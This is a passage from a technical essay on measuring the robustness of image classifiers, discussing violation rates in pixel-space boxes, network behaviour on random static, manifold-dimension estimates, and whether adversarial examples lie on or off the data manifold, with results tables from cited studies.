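where violation counts as 1 if an input breaks the property and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is therefore too low if violations are concentrated where natural inputs are dense, too high if they are concentrated where natural inputs are sparse, and exactly right if the two are uncorrelated.

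Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimated both a uniform and a data-weighted violation rate for classifiers with two inputs. They divided the unit square into at least 62,500 cells and estimated the classifier's error rate in each cell from random points. The plain average of these error rates is the uniform violation rate. For the data-weighted rate, they multiplied each cell's error rate by the estimated share of the data in that cell and added the results.

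| Dataset | Uniform rate | Data-weighted rate | Error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge set by Siemens Mobility | 0.30% | 0.49% | 1.80% |
| Synthetic, sparse data | 0.80% | 0.83% | 8.00% |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.79% |

On the Siemens data, most errors were near the boundary between the classes, where the data were also dense, so the uniform violation rate was lower than the probability of failure. This is another case showing that a violation rate isn't always an upper bound on that probability. On the sparse synthetic data, which were spread almost evenly, the two were nearly equal.

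The last column is a reason for caution. The data-weighted rate is supposed to be the probability of misclassification, so it should be close to the error on test data, but for the sparse dataset it is about a tenth of that error. This is probably because most cells contained no data, and Zhao and colleagues used the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label for those cells. A cell in which the classifier is always wrong would then count as free of errors. The comparison between the first two columns is more trustworthy than either column alone.

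This method doesn't extend to pixel space. With 250 divisions per axis, a box for 32 × 32 color images would have about 10^7,366 cells.

### The whole pixel range

The boxes discussed so far cover the full range of every pixel, or close to it. Researchers also compute violation rates in much smaller boxes around a single photograph, and the objection applies differently to those.

When every pixel can vary freely, a typical point in the box looks like random static. It has no correct label, so "the share of the box that the network misclassifies" has no meaning. A violation rate makes sense only for a property that doesn't depend on a correct label, such as "never answer 'green light'" or "always report low confidence". The same applies to the traffic-light box, because everything outside its red patch is static.

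The rate in such a box measures how often the network gives a particular kind of answer to static. This may be useful to an engineer who wants to know, for example, whether the network recognizes meaningless input. But we can't assume either of the premises above, so the rate alone doesn't limit how often the network could fail on photographs.

### A small box around a photograph

In the local version, the inputs form a box around a photograph, and each pixel value may differ from the photograph's by at most the box's half-width, ε. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or 8 gray levels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for example, tests networks on uniform samples from this box.

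A typical point of the box is the photograph with faint noise. Each value moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, and the average square of such a move is ε²/3. (This ignores values so close to 0 or 1 that they cannot move the full distance.) Adding up over all the values gives

squared distance from the photograph ≈ D × ε²/3 = 3,072 × (8/255)²/3 ≈ 1.008,

so the distance is about 1.0. It varies very little, and nearly every sample is between 0.98 and 1.03 away.

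To see how much of this movement stays on the manifold, suppose that the manifold is nearly flat at this scale and has d = 20 dimensions. Independent noise has the same average square in every direction, so the share of the squared length that lies along the manifold is d/D = 20/3,072, or 0.65%. A typical sample has moved about 0.08 along the manifold and 1.0 away from it. Even with d = 200, the share would be only 6.5%. (Photographs full of fine texture may be an exception, since Guth and colleagues found nearly full-dimensional surroundings for them.)

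Strictly speaking, then, the objection applies here as well, because almost the whole box is off-manifold. But its practical force is much weaker. People can still recognize the photograph under such faint noise, and it still has a correct label. Yang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, so boxes with a half-width of 0.031 around images of different classes never overlap. (This is a low bar, as it takes only one very different pixel to separate two images, and Yang and colleagues did not test what people see.)

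The violation rate in a small box around a photograph measures how likely faint noise, uniform and independent across pixels, is to change the network's answer. The average of this rate over photographs drawn from the data distribution is one minus what *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) calls total statistical robustness, which counts unchanged answers. The average is a real probability of failure for a camera with this kind of noise.

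Few cameras have exactly such noise. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out, noise may be stronger in the dark parts of an image, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves. They regard the usual uniform and Gaussian choices as merely illustrative, and propose to look for the least favorable distribution within an allowed set. They prove that

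failure under a fixed distribution ≤ failure under the least favorable one ≤ share of inputs with any violation nearby.

If every distribution is allowed, the last two are equal, since the least favorable distribution can put all its probability on a single violating point.

The density-ratio bound doesn't help us infer the violation rate under one kind of noise from the rate under another. Uniform noise with a half-width of 4/255 has 2^3,072 times the density of uniform noise with a half-width of 8/255 wherever the two overlap. Smaller differences in width matter too. *PREMAP* (2024) reports that widening a box's half-width from 0.06 to 0.07 increases its volume by tens of orders of magnitude.

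A network can also have a very low violation rate in a small box around a photograph and still fail on the photograph itself. For example, if a network fails on every image within a distance of 0.9 of the photograph and on no others, its violation rate in the box is less than one in a hundred billion, because nearly all samples are about 1.0 away. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) similarly observes that the usual definition of probabilistic robustness limits the share of violating neighbors but doesn't emphasize a correct answer on the original image. We can easily check whether the network fails on any photograph we have by running it on that photograph.

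A low rate also doesn't rule out adversarial examples. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across 229 networks and seven datasets. Training against adversarial examples generally also improved resistance to random noise. Methods designed for random noise preserved more accuracy on unaltered images but produced networks less resistant to adversarial examples. So two networks can have similar rates in the small box and differ greatly in how easily an attacker can fool them.

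### A patch that an attacker controls

A patch box fixes most of a photograph and lets a few neighboring pixels take any color, as if someone had put a sticker on a traffic sign. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) uses patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels in 32 × 32 images, which leaves between 27 and 108 values free. A typical point in the box is the photograph with a small square of colored static on it.

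Such an image is off-manifold, but it usually has a correct label, because even the largest of these patches covers only 3.5% of the picture. If the patch covers the digit that distinguishes one speed-limit sign from another, though, some fillings might form a different digit, and a network that classifies the sign by the new digit would be correct.

The box is meant to describe interference, so it can reasonably contain images that no camera produces in normal use. However, attackers don't choose colors uniformly. Someone who can search using the network's gradients, which indicate how to change each pixel to make an error more likely, needs only one violating pattern. Protection against this person depends on whether the violation rate is exactly zero. For this reason, Zhao links worst-case measures to security, and proportions to safety and reliability.

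The violation rate does measure how often an attacker succeeds by filling the patch at random. If the rate is v, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − v)^k. At a rate of one in a million, the attacker would need about 700,000 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success.

Uniform colors are again a poor model for accidental patches, such as dirt or a sunbeam, because dirt tends to be dark and a sunbeam only adds brightness. If dirt kept each of 27 free values in the lower half of its range, and the values were spread evenly over that region, M would be 2^27, or about 134 million. A violation rate of one in a million would then be compatible with failure on every dirty sign.

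## What do networks do on the unnatural inputs that fill the box?

A violation rate over the full pixel range depends almost entirely on how the network responds to static. Some researchers have searched for meaningless images that produce a particular output, and others have fed networks random images. The results are very different, and readers can easily mistake a finding about the searched-for images for one about random images.

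### Early findings

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that people cannot recognize but that a network labels with high confidence. They used an evolutionary search that started from uniformly random pixels, repeatedly changed some of them at random, and kept each new image that the network scored higher for some class than any earlier image. With a network trained on MNIST digits, the search took fewer than 50 rounds to find images of static that the network labeled as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence.

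The same search mostly failed on a network that sorts images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across classes was 21.59%, and only 45 classes had an image that reached 99%. A second version of the search built images from regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes, and reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. But strongly patterned images compress well, so they too fill a negligible part of the box, by the same counting argument as for photographs.

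Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the MNIST network with the patterned images as an extra class. The new network classified those images correctly, but another search found new ones that fooled it, and the same thing happened through many rounds of retraining. This shows that such images exist and are hard to eliminate. It doesn't show how common they are, because a search that selects the best image thousands of times in a row can find images that random sampling would never hit.

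A few years later, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how strongly a network reacts to small changes at different places in pixel space. If we add faint Gaussian noise of variance s to every value of an image x, the class probabilities f change by an average squared amount of

E‖f(x + noise) − f(x)‖² ≈ s × ‖J(x)‖²,

where J(x) is the table of slopes of each class probability with respect to each pixel, and ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of their squares. A large J means that the answer is unstable at x.

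They measured J, the network's sensitivity, along ellipses through pixel space for an MNIST network that classified all of its training images correctly. One ellipse passed through three training digits of different classes. Sensitivity fell sharply near each digit and rose again in between, where the images are blends that don't look like any digit. It stayed level along random ellipses, which almost certainly pass nowhere near a digit. Part of this contrast may only reflect confidence, since the network's output probabilities hardly change when one of them is close to 1. But a second measure, which counts how often the network's internal units switch on or off along the path, showed the same pattern.

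Among thousands of networks, those with a smaller average sensitivity J at test images generally had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Novak and colleagues conclude that comparing networks by a property of this kind requires taking the input domain into account. A uniform violation rate is measured on static, and the one network they tested on static behaved quite differently there than it did near the data.

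### Random static without a search

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) sampled inputs at random, as one must to estimate a violation rate. They gave a million white-noise images to an MNIST network with 99.2% test accuracy, and it classified most of them as 8.

Borji and Lin tested seven ImageNet networks on a million noise images each. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet put all million images into one class. The most varied network, ResNet-101, used 461 of its 1,000 classes. The images weren't quite uniform noise, because Borji and Lin had mixed in some faint structure, and they were only 32 × 32 pixels, while the networks had been trained on 224 × 224 images. With those reservations, the result suggests what violation rates over a full pixel range may look like. If a property forbids the class that GoogLeNet assigned to these images, the violation rate on this noise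 is practically 100%. If it forbids any other class, the rate is probably below three in a million. Either way, we learn little more from the rate than which class the network assigns to noise.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) offers a possible reason. As inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. If the classes are equally common, that guess gives each one the same probability. A network that gives nearly the same output for all static will tend to pick the same class every time, even if that class is only slightly more probable than the others.

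This contradicts a common belief that networks are always confidently wrong far from their data. A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives that belief some support. It applies to networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If we multiply an image by a larger and larger number, the units eventually stop switching on or off, and each class score becomes a straight-line function of the multiplier. Unless two classes have identical slopes, the lead of the top class then grows without limit and its confidence approaches 100%. But the multiplier must also grow without limit, and pixel values stop at 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply inside the box, as Hein and colleagues point out.

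### The perceptual manifold

The most ambitious claims about static come from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class with high confidence:

{ x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

This set is a region of the box, and its volume is the violation rate for the property "never give class c with more than 90% confidence". The definition doesn't require the set to be thin or smooth, despite its name.

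To collect members of the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from an image of uniform noise. They move the image a small step in the direction that raises the log probability of class c fastest, then reset any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1. They repeat this until the confidence passes 0.9, keep the image and start again with fresh noise. For CIFAR-10, they gathered up to a million images per class.

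They then estimate the dimension of the collection with the two-nearest-neighbors estimator and with the participation ratio. The participation ratio starts from the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the images along the principal directions of their spread:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If a few directions dominate, the ratio is close to the number of those directions. The table gives the main results, with photographs for comparison. CLIP is a model from OpenAI that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Its set is all images with a similarity score of at least 0.6.

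| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbors estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Set of a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Sets of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP's set for "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
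| Set of a standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |
| Photographs of scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP's sets for descriptions of such scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP's result for a string of random letters was statistically indistinguishable from its results for real descriptions. All of its samples looked like noise, whatever the text.

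Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly after an attacker changes each value by up to 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have sets of lower dimension. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some samples from them were recognizable animals. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples still looked meaningless.

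They infer that machines and people are "exponentially misaligned" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. By this argument, a network must assign exponentially more images to "cat" than people do, and a set with 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions "fills up nearly all of image space". If that were right, a uniform violation rate would measure something enormous.

### From dimension to volume

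We can test the inference on a classifier simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose it labels a 32 × 32 image "bright" if the average of its 3,072 values is above 0.552. The average of uniform static is 0.500, give or take 0.005, so a random image gets the label about once in 10^23 tries. A search that starts from static makes every value slightly larger and stops after an increase of about 0.052, or 13 gray levels. The squared distance from the starting image is then about 8, compared with 512 between two random images. The resulting images are still static and vary about equally in every direction except overall brightness, so their participation ratio is about 3,071. The set of "bright" images has full dimension and comes close to nearly every random image, but it fills only about 10^−23 of the box.

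Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on sampled noise images, but a search still found high-confidence images close to the noise. Random samples and searches are therefore different kinds of evidence.

The participation ratio also depends heavily on the starting images. If the search moves each image only a short way, the results vary in nearly the same directions as the images it started from, whatever the network has learned. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give an approximate rule for how the ratio depends on the size of the sample. For N images of plain static in which we observe every pixel, it reduces to

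1 / (measured ratio) ≈ 1/N + 1/D.

A million untouched noise images would therefore have a measured ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. The standard networks have almost the same values, about 3,060 and over 130,000. The other estimator has the same problem. A rough calculation for a million images of 32 × 32 static gives about 470, close to the reported lower limit of 500.

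Starting the searches from photographs instead of noise should give a much lower participation ratio. Salvatore and colleagues ran such searches from photographs of other things toward the class "truck" to compare the distances, which were slightly shorter than from noise. For a standard network, the searches change the photographs very little. If the squared distance is about 1, the change adds little to the variance of the photographs, which for CIFAR-10 is roughly 190 summed over all pixel values, so the participation ratio would stay near 10. Searches from noise give a ratio of about 3,060, even though both kinds of search end in the same set, the images that the network confidently classifies as trucks.

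Dependence on the starting point would also explain why random letters gave CLIP the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom". The search method matters too. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, also adjusted images to match a text according to CLIP, but they built each image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224, and adjusted all the layers together. With small random shifts and added noise during the search, this produced recognizable volcanoes and streets, while changing the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Some of their pictures may fall short of the 0.6 threshold, so they may not belong to the same sets. Even so, a search that ends in static doesn't show that there are no other kinds of image to find.

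An image can't have a probability above 0.9 for two classes at once, so the ten sets of a CIFAR-10 network don't overlap. At least nine of them must therefore each fill less than half of the box, yet all ten have participation ratios of about 3,060. The evidence for CLIP is more direct. Against a description such as "an image of a cat", white noise typically scores about 0.25 and typical photographs of cats score about 0.3. Both scores are far below the threshold of 0.6, so neither typical noise nor typical cat photographs are in the set.

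Salvatore and colleagues mention the volume of an ellipsoid fitted to a standard network's set, which they model with radii between 6 and 30. A 3,072-dimensional ellipsoid with such radii has about 10^275 times the volume of the box, so most of it must lie outside the box. Similarly, a ball fitted to the spread of uniform noise has 10^234 times the volume of the box, even though the noise fills the box and never falls outside it.

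### The human side of the comparison

Salvatore and colleagues count only natural images for people but every input for networks. A like-for-like comparison would include all the images that people confidently call a cat. That set also has full dimension, because people still see a cat when faint noise is added in any direction. Changing each value of a single photograph by at most one gray level gives about 3^3,072, or 10^1,466, versions that look the same, so the images that people call a cat are also "exponentially many".

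The participation ratio doesn't reflect this. Suppose we add noise of 46 gray levels to every CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat. Many of the cats would still be recognizable. The images now vary in all 3,072 directions, but the ratio rises only from 10 to about 23, because differences between the photographs still account for most of the variance.

For the same reason, a low ratio doesn't prove that a set is thin. Static in which each pixel varies independently by 0.2 has a participation ratio of 3,072. Letting the overall brightness of the images vary by 0.05 adds variance in only one direction, but it lowers the ratio to about 260, roughly the value for the most robust networks. A change in one direction can't fully explain the low ratios in those networks, though, because their variances were spread over a much wider range and the two-nearest-neighbors estimates fell as well.

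People and networks do respond differently to static. Salvatore and colleagues found squares of colored noise that networks classified with 90% confidence, for nearly every network and class they tried. No person would be 90% sure that such a square was a truck. But we can't determine from the dimensions how much of the box these images fill.

### What static can tell us about robustness

The correlation across the 18 networks holds despite this criticism, but it may have a different explanation from the one proposed. The dimension may mainly reflect how far the search has to move from its starting noise. In a standard network it barely has to move, so the resulting images keep the dimension of the noise. In a robust network the average squared distance can reach about 600. After moving that far, the images depend more on the network and less on the starting noise, and their dimension falls.

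When Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs instead of static, the networks that had been hard to push from static were also hard to push from photographs. A network's behavior far from the data manifold therefore indicated something about how easily someone could attack it near the manifold. This is the best evidence in their paper that off-manifold behavior is relevant.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because robust networks typically give only 60–70% confidence to test photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 is higher than a robust network's confidence on a typical photograph, and this must add to the distance. Repeating the search with a threshold adjusted to each network would show how much of the correlation remains.

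In robust networks, the map of which pixels most affect the output often makes sense to people. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found that such maps occur together with off-manifold robustness, meaning that the network's output changes less when an image moves slightly off the manifold than when it moves slightly along it. This result applies only close to images, and a uniform draw from the full box lands far from all of them.

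For each digit, Borji and Lin averaged the noise images that their MNIST network had given that label. For most digits, the average visibly resembled the digit. When they classified real test digits by the best match among these ten averages, they got 25.8% right, against 10% by chance. The labels a network gives to noise therefore contain some information about what it learned. That information lies in which noise images get which label, and the violation rate discards it by only counting violations.

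These relationships hold for networks that weren't trained on static, and training on it can weaken them. Hein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalizes high confidence on noise images and on the image within 0.3 of each where the network is most confident. Confidence on noise dropped a lot, while test error stayed about the same as with ordinary training. The violation rate for "always report low confidence on static" would therefore fall greatly, with little change in accuracy on photographs. Confidence also fell on unrelated kinds of images and, in some cases, on adversarial examples. Still, a manufacturer could meet a target for the violation rate by training on static, and the rate would then be a worse guide to the network's behavior on other inputs.

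A robust network does not necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust ImageNet networks on recognizable images instead of static. They consider meaningless images a less direct test, since classifiers learn to tell objects from one another and not from arbitrary non-objects. For each pair among four networks, they searched the latent space of a generative model for images that the two networks confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

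Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to split it from another. The average had to be near 50%, because exactly one of the two networks matches a person's answer on every such image. But the results do show that none of the four was reliably the one that matched. The fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

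### What uniform draws would settle

The search by Salvatore and colleagues checks the network's confidence on the starting image before taking a step, and stops if it is already above the threshold. The share of runs that stop immediately is therefore an unbiased estimate of the fraction of the box's volume that the set occupies. Their paper reports dimensions and distances but not this share, although their runs must have produced it.

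If a standard network confidently classified 8% of static images as "cat", the claim of a huge volume would be right for that class. If it classified none of a million static images that way, the confident "cat" inputs would very probably fill less than three millionths of the box. If the network has low confidence on static, as *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* describes, we would expect the fraction to be near zero for every class. If it has a confident default class, we would expect a large fraction for that class and tiny fractions for the other nine.

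Running this on all 18 networks would test whether the violation rate is related to robust accuracy, which we can't learn from the dimensions. The comparison should include several networks with similar training, because otherwise the rate might only separate networks trained on adversarial examples from the rest. Most networks might also give no confident answers in a million draws. We then couldn't distinguish their rates from zero, and ranking them would require a method for very rare events, such as the splitting method of Webb and colleagues.

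## Do adversarial examples lie on or off the data manifold?

Adversarial examples are very close to photographs, unlike static, which is far from all of them. If adversarial examples are also off the data manifold, a network can be reliable on natural images but unreliable in a thin layer around them. If some of them lie on the manifold, a camera could in principle produce them, and they are ordinary errors that someone found by searching for them.

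Even faint grain moves a photograph off the data manifold, so learning that an adversarial example lies strictly off it is uninformative. More useful questions are how much of an adversarial change points along the manifold, and whether a search restricted to the manifold can still make the network fail.

### What a test needs

Both questions require a description of the manifold, which researchers usually take from a generative model. The model's decoder, dec, turns a latent vector z into an image, and its encoder, enc, turns an image back into a latent vector. The images the decoder can produce stand in for the manifold. If a program generated the images, that program is an exact decoder, but a decoder for photographs has to be learned from examples and is only an approximation.

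With a decoder we can project a changed image x̃ onto the manifold, which means finding the nearest image that the decoder can produce:

π(x̃) = dec(z*), where z* minimizes ‖dec(z) − x̃‖.

We then compare two distances: from the adversarial example x̃ to π(x̃), the nearest point on the manifold, and from x̃ to the original image x. If the change ran along the manifold, x̃ is still on it and the distance to π(x̃) is zero. If the change left the manifold at a right angle, π(x̃) is x itself and the two distances are equal.

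The decoder also allows a search that stays on the manifold. The ordinary attack and the restricted one are almost the same optimization problem:

pixel-space attack: choose δ to maximize Loss(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε and x + δ in [0,1]^D,

latent-space attack: choose ζ to maximize Loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with every |ζⱼ| ≤ η and z = enc(x).

Here f is the network, y is the correct label, and the loss is large when the network gives y a low probability. Both attacks usually use projected gradient descent, which moves in small steps, like Salvatore and colleagues' search from static, but also keeps the change within ε or η. In the latent attack, the gradient passes through the decoder, so the attack can move the image only in directions that the decoder can. The limits ε and η are in different units, so setting both to 0.3 does not make the attacks equally strong.

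A small step in latent space can change an image's correct label, whereas we can safely assume that a very small change to its pixels does not. If the step turns a handwritten 5 into a 6, a network that answers "6" is right. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) therefore counts x̃ as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the network's answer differs from y while y is still the most probable label under the true data distribution. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs, so researchers need a substitute for this condition.

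### Letters, clothes and faces

Stutz and colleagues made a dataset with a known manifold, called FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and outputs a 28 × 28 image. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the networks classified as male or female). For each class in these three datasets, they trained a separate generative model with ten latent variables, so that a search inside the model for "5" would produce only fives.

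The classifiers had three or four convolutional layers, which is small by today's standards. Stutz and colleagues trained five networks for each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. The pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 and stopped as soon as the predicted class changed.

For 4,377 adversarial examples on FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the changes were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The EMNIST experiment used a crude approximation of the manifold around each image, the flat subspace through the image and its 50 nearest neighbors, and gave the same result.

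The latent attack also succeeded on all four datasets, although Stutz and colleagues found these examples significantly harder to obtain. The changes made sense to people, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. On CelebA, the generated faces were often unrealistic, so it is doubtful that those examples were on the manifold. An earlier study of points on two concentric spheres had also found errors on a known manifold.

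Test error and the success rate of the latent attack both fell as the number of training images grew. They were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST, and less closely on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like real mistakes. The success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed with test error, except for networks trained on adversarial examples.

This matters for violation rates because, in the comparison by Salvatore and colleagues, networks that were hard to push from static to a confident answer also tended to resist pixel attacks. But if resistance to pixel attacks doesn't improve with test accuracy, we can't use it to infer a network's accuracy on natural images from its response to static. Stutz and colleagues varied only the amount of training data for a given type of network, though, so resistance and accuracy may still be related across different architectures or training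 methods.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalization, meaning accuracy on new images from the same source. This is partly true by definition, since an on-manifold adversarial example with an unchanged label is a possible natural image that the network gets wrong. But test error weights each error by how often it occurs, while an attack's success rate measures the share of images with at least one error nearby. A rare kind of error that is close to many images could therefore add little to test error and still raise the attack's success rate a lot.

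### How much of this is chance?

A random change would also be nearly at a right angle to the manifold, so the right angle alone is not evidence of anything specific to neural networks. On FONTS, the font and letter stay fixed during the projection, which leaves six adjustable numbers (two for shifting, two for shearing, one each for size and rotation). As with faint noise around a photograph, on average a fraction d/D of a random change's squared length lies along the manifold. With 784 pixels, that is 6/784 = 0.77%, so the distance to the manifold is about 99.6% of the change's length.

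The same arithmetic predicts that on-manifold examples will be harder to find. Suppose that near x the correct class leads by m, and that this lead changes linearly with slope g. The shortest change that removes the lead has length m/‖g‖. If the change must stay on the manifold, only the part of the slope that runs along it, g_T, can help, and the shortest change has length m/‖g_T‖. For a slope in a random direction,

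‖g‖ / ‖g_T‖ ≈ √(D/d) = √(784/6) ≈ 11.

The on-manifold change would have to be about 11 times as long, even if the network were no more sensitive to a step off the manifold than to an equal step along it. (Stutz and colleagues limited the change to each pixel instead of the total length, so the factor for their attack would differ.)

The projections are good evidence that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold. But we would expect the same result if networks were equally weak in all directions and most directions led off the manifold, so the projections aren't evidence that networks are especially weak there.

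### Sixty-six million curves

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built a harder test with a known manifold. Each image is a 60 × 60 drawing of a curve, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a latent vector into 100 points along the curve, then turns those points into the image. The program can also compute the correct label from the points, so Kindermans and Staats could check after every attack whether the correct label had changed.

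A ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, correctly labeled 98.75% of new curves after training on 66,355,200 curves, none of them repeated. That is about 55 times the number of images in ImageNet. The task isn't trivial, since the same network reached only 89.35% when trained on about 33,000 images.

| Network and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard network, no attack | 98.75% |
| Standard network, pixel attack of length 0.15 | 12.86% |
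| Standard network, strongest latent attack | 94.8% |
| Network trained with pixel noise, pixel attack of length 0.15 | 92.84% |

A pixel change of length 0.15 is very hard to see. Spread evenly over the 3,600 pixels, it would change each one by 0.0025. For the latent attack, Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes from 0.01875 to 4.8, and 0.075 was the most effective. A length of 0.075 in latent space isn't comparable to 0.15 in pixel space, but this matters less here because none of the nine sizes brought accuracy below 94.8%.

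Counting directions explains the right angles, but it is difficult to explain this result the same way. The image depends on 100 points with two coordinates each, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions. If the network were equally sensitive in all directions, on-manifold changes would have to be about √(3,600/200) ≈ 4 times as long as pixel changes to fool it about as often, or about 0.6 instead of 0.15. Even with only 14 dimensions, the number of latent variables in a simpler version of the dataset, the length would be about 2.4. Moving a ten-pixel stretch of a thin black line sideways by one pixel changes the image by about 4.5. The latent attack could move the image much farther than this, and it still rarely succeeded. On these curves, the network seems to be more reliable along the manifold than across it.

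However, the 94.8% may be somewhat too high. If an attack that raises the loss for the original label can move far enough, it will turn the curve into a clear example of the other class, and the network's new answer will be correct. Kindermans and Staats found that larger attacks changed more of the true labels and produced curves that were easier to classify. A search that stopped at the first real mistake might find more of them. In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) distinguishes in general terms between whether a failure exists within a certain distance of a natural input and whether a particular attack can reach it.

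Even so, the latent attack raised the error rate from 1.25% on the test set to 5.2%. A network's accuracy on random natural inputs therefore doesn't measure how well it would do against someone who searches for natural inputs that it gets wrong.

### Errors near the true boundary

Because the true labels can be computed, Kindermans and Staats could also measure how difficult each curve was. They moved through latent space until the true label changed, and used the smallest attack size that changed it as an upper limit on the curve's distance from the true class boundary. They guided this search with the gradients of another network, which they had trained on the simpler curves, so that the tested network's mistakes would not affect the search.

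Only 6% of all curves were within 0.01875 of the boundary, but 53% of the misclassified ones were. In many of these, the crossing is too small for people to see easily. The errors from the latent attack were also closer to the boundary than typical curves, though not as close as ordinary test errors. Kindermans and Staats call such mistakes excusable. But the pixel attack worked on almost any curve, including ones with a big, obvious loop.

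Kindermans and Staats then trained a network on curves with random noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. This removed most of the vulnerability to pixel attacks (see table), and most of the remaining errors were again on difficult curves. They compare adding noise to inflating the manifold like a balloon, so that small pixel changes no longer move an image off it. They calculate that leaving the manifold accounts for 92% of the successful attacks on the standard network.

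The experiment doesn't establish that interpretation. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 on 3,600 pixels has a length of about 4.8, and practically every noisy image is between 4.6 and 5.0 away from its clean original. So the network almost never saw a training image within 0.15 of a clean one, where the adversarial examples are. Training on noise made the network steadier in a region the noise almost never reached, which could happen for reasons other than the one proposed. An attack on the noise-trained network still did far more damage than random noise of the same length, and most of the attack's effect came from its off-manifold part.

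Doubling the resolution to 120 × 120 pixels widened the gap between the effects of latent and pixel attacks. Accuracy was 99.59% without an attack and 98.62% under the strongest latent attack, while the standard network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. The noise-trained network kept 88.52% accuracy under a pixel attack of length 0.30, the same change per pixel as 0.15 at the lower resolution. Kindermans and Staats don't expect the noise defense to keep working as the number of pixels grows.

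### On-manifold attacks on photographs

The results for photographs look quite different. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that latent attacks were very effective, including against networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on pixel-space adversarial examples). The table gives each network's accuracy under projected gradient descent in pixel space and in the latent space of a generative model.

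| Dataset and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, pixel-adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST, latent-adversarial | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10, latent-adversarial | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
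| ImageNet, standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, pixel-adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet, latent-adversarial | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |

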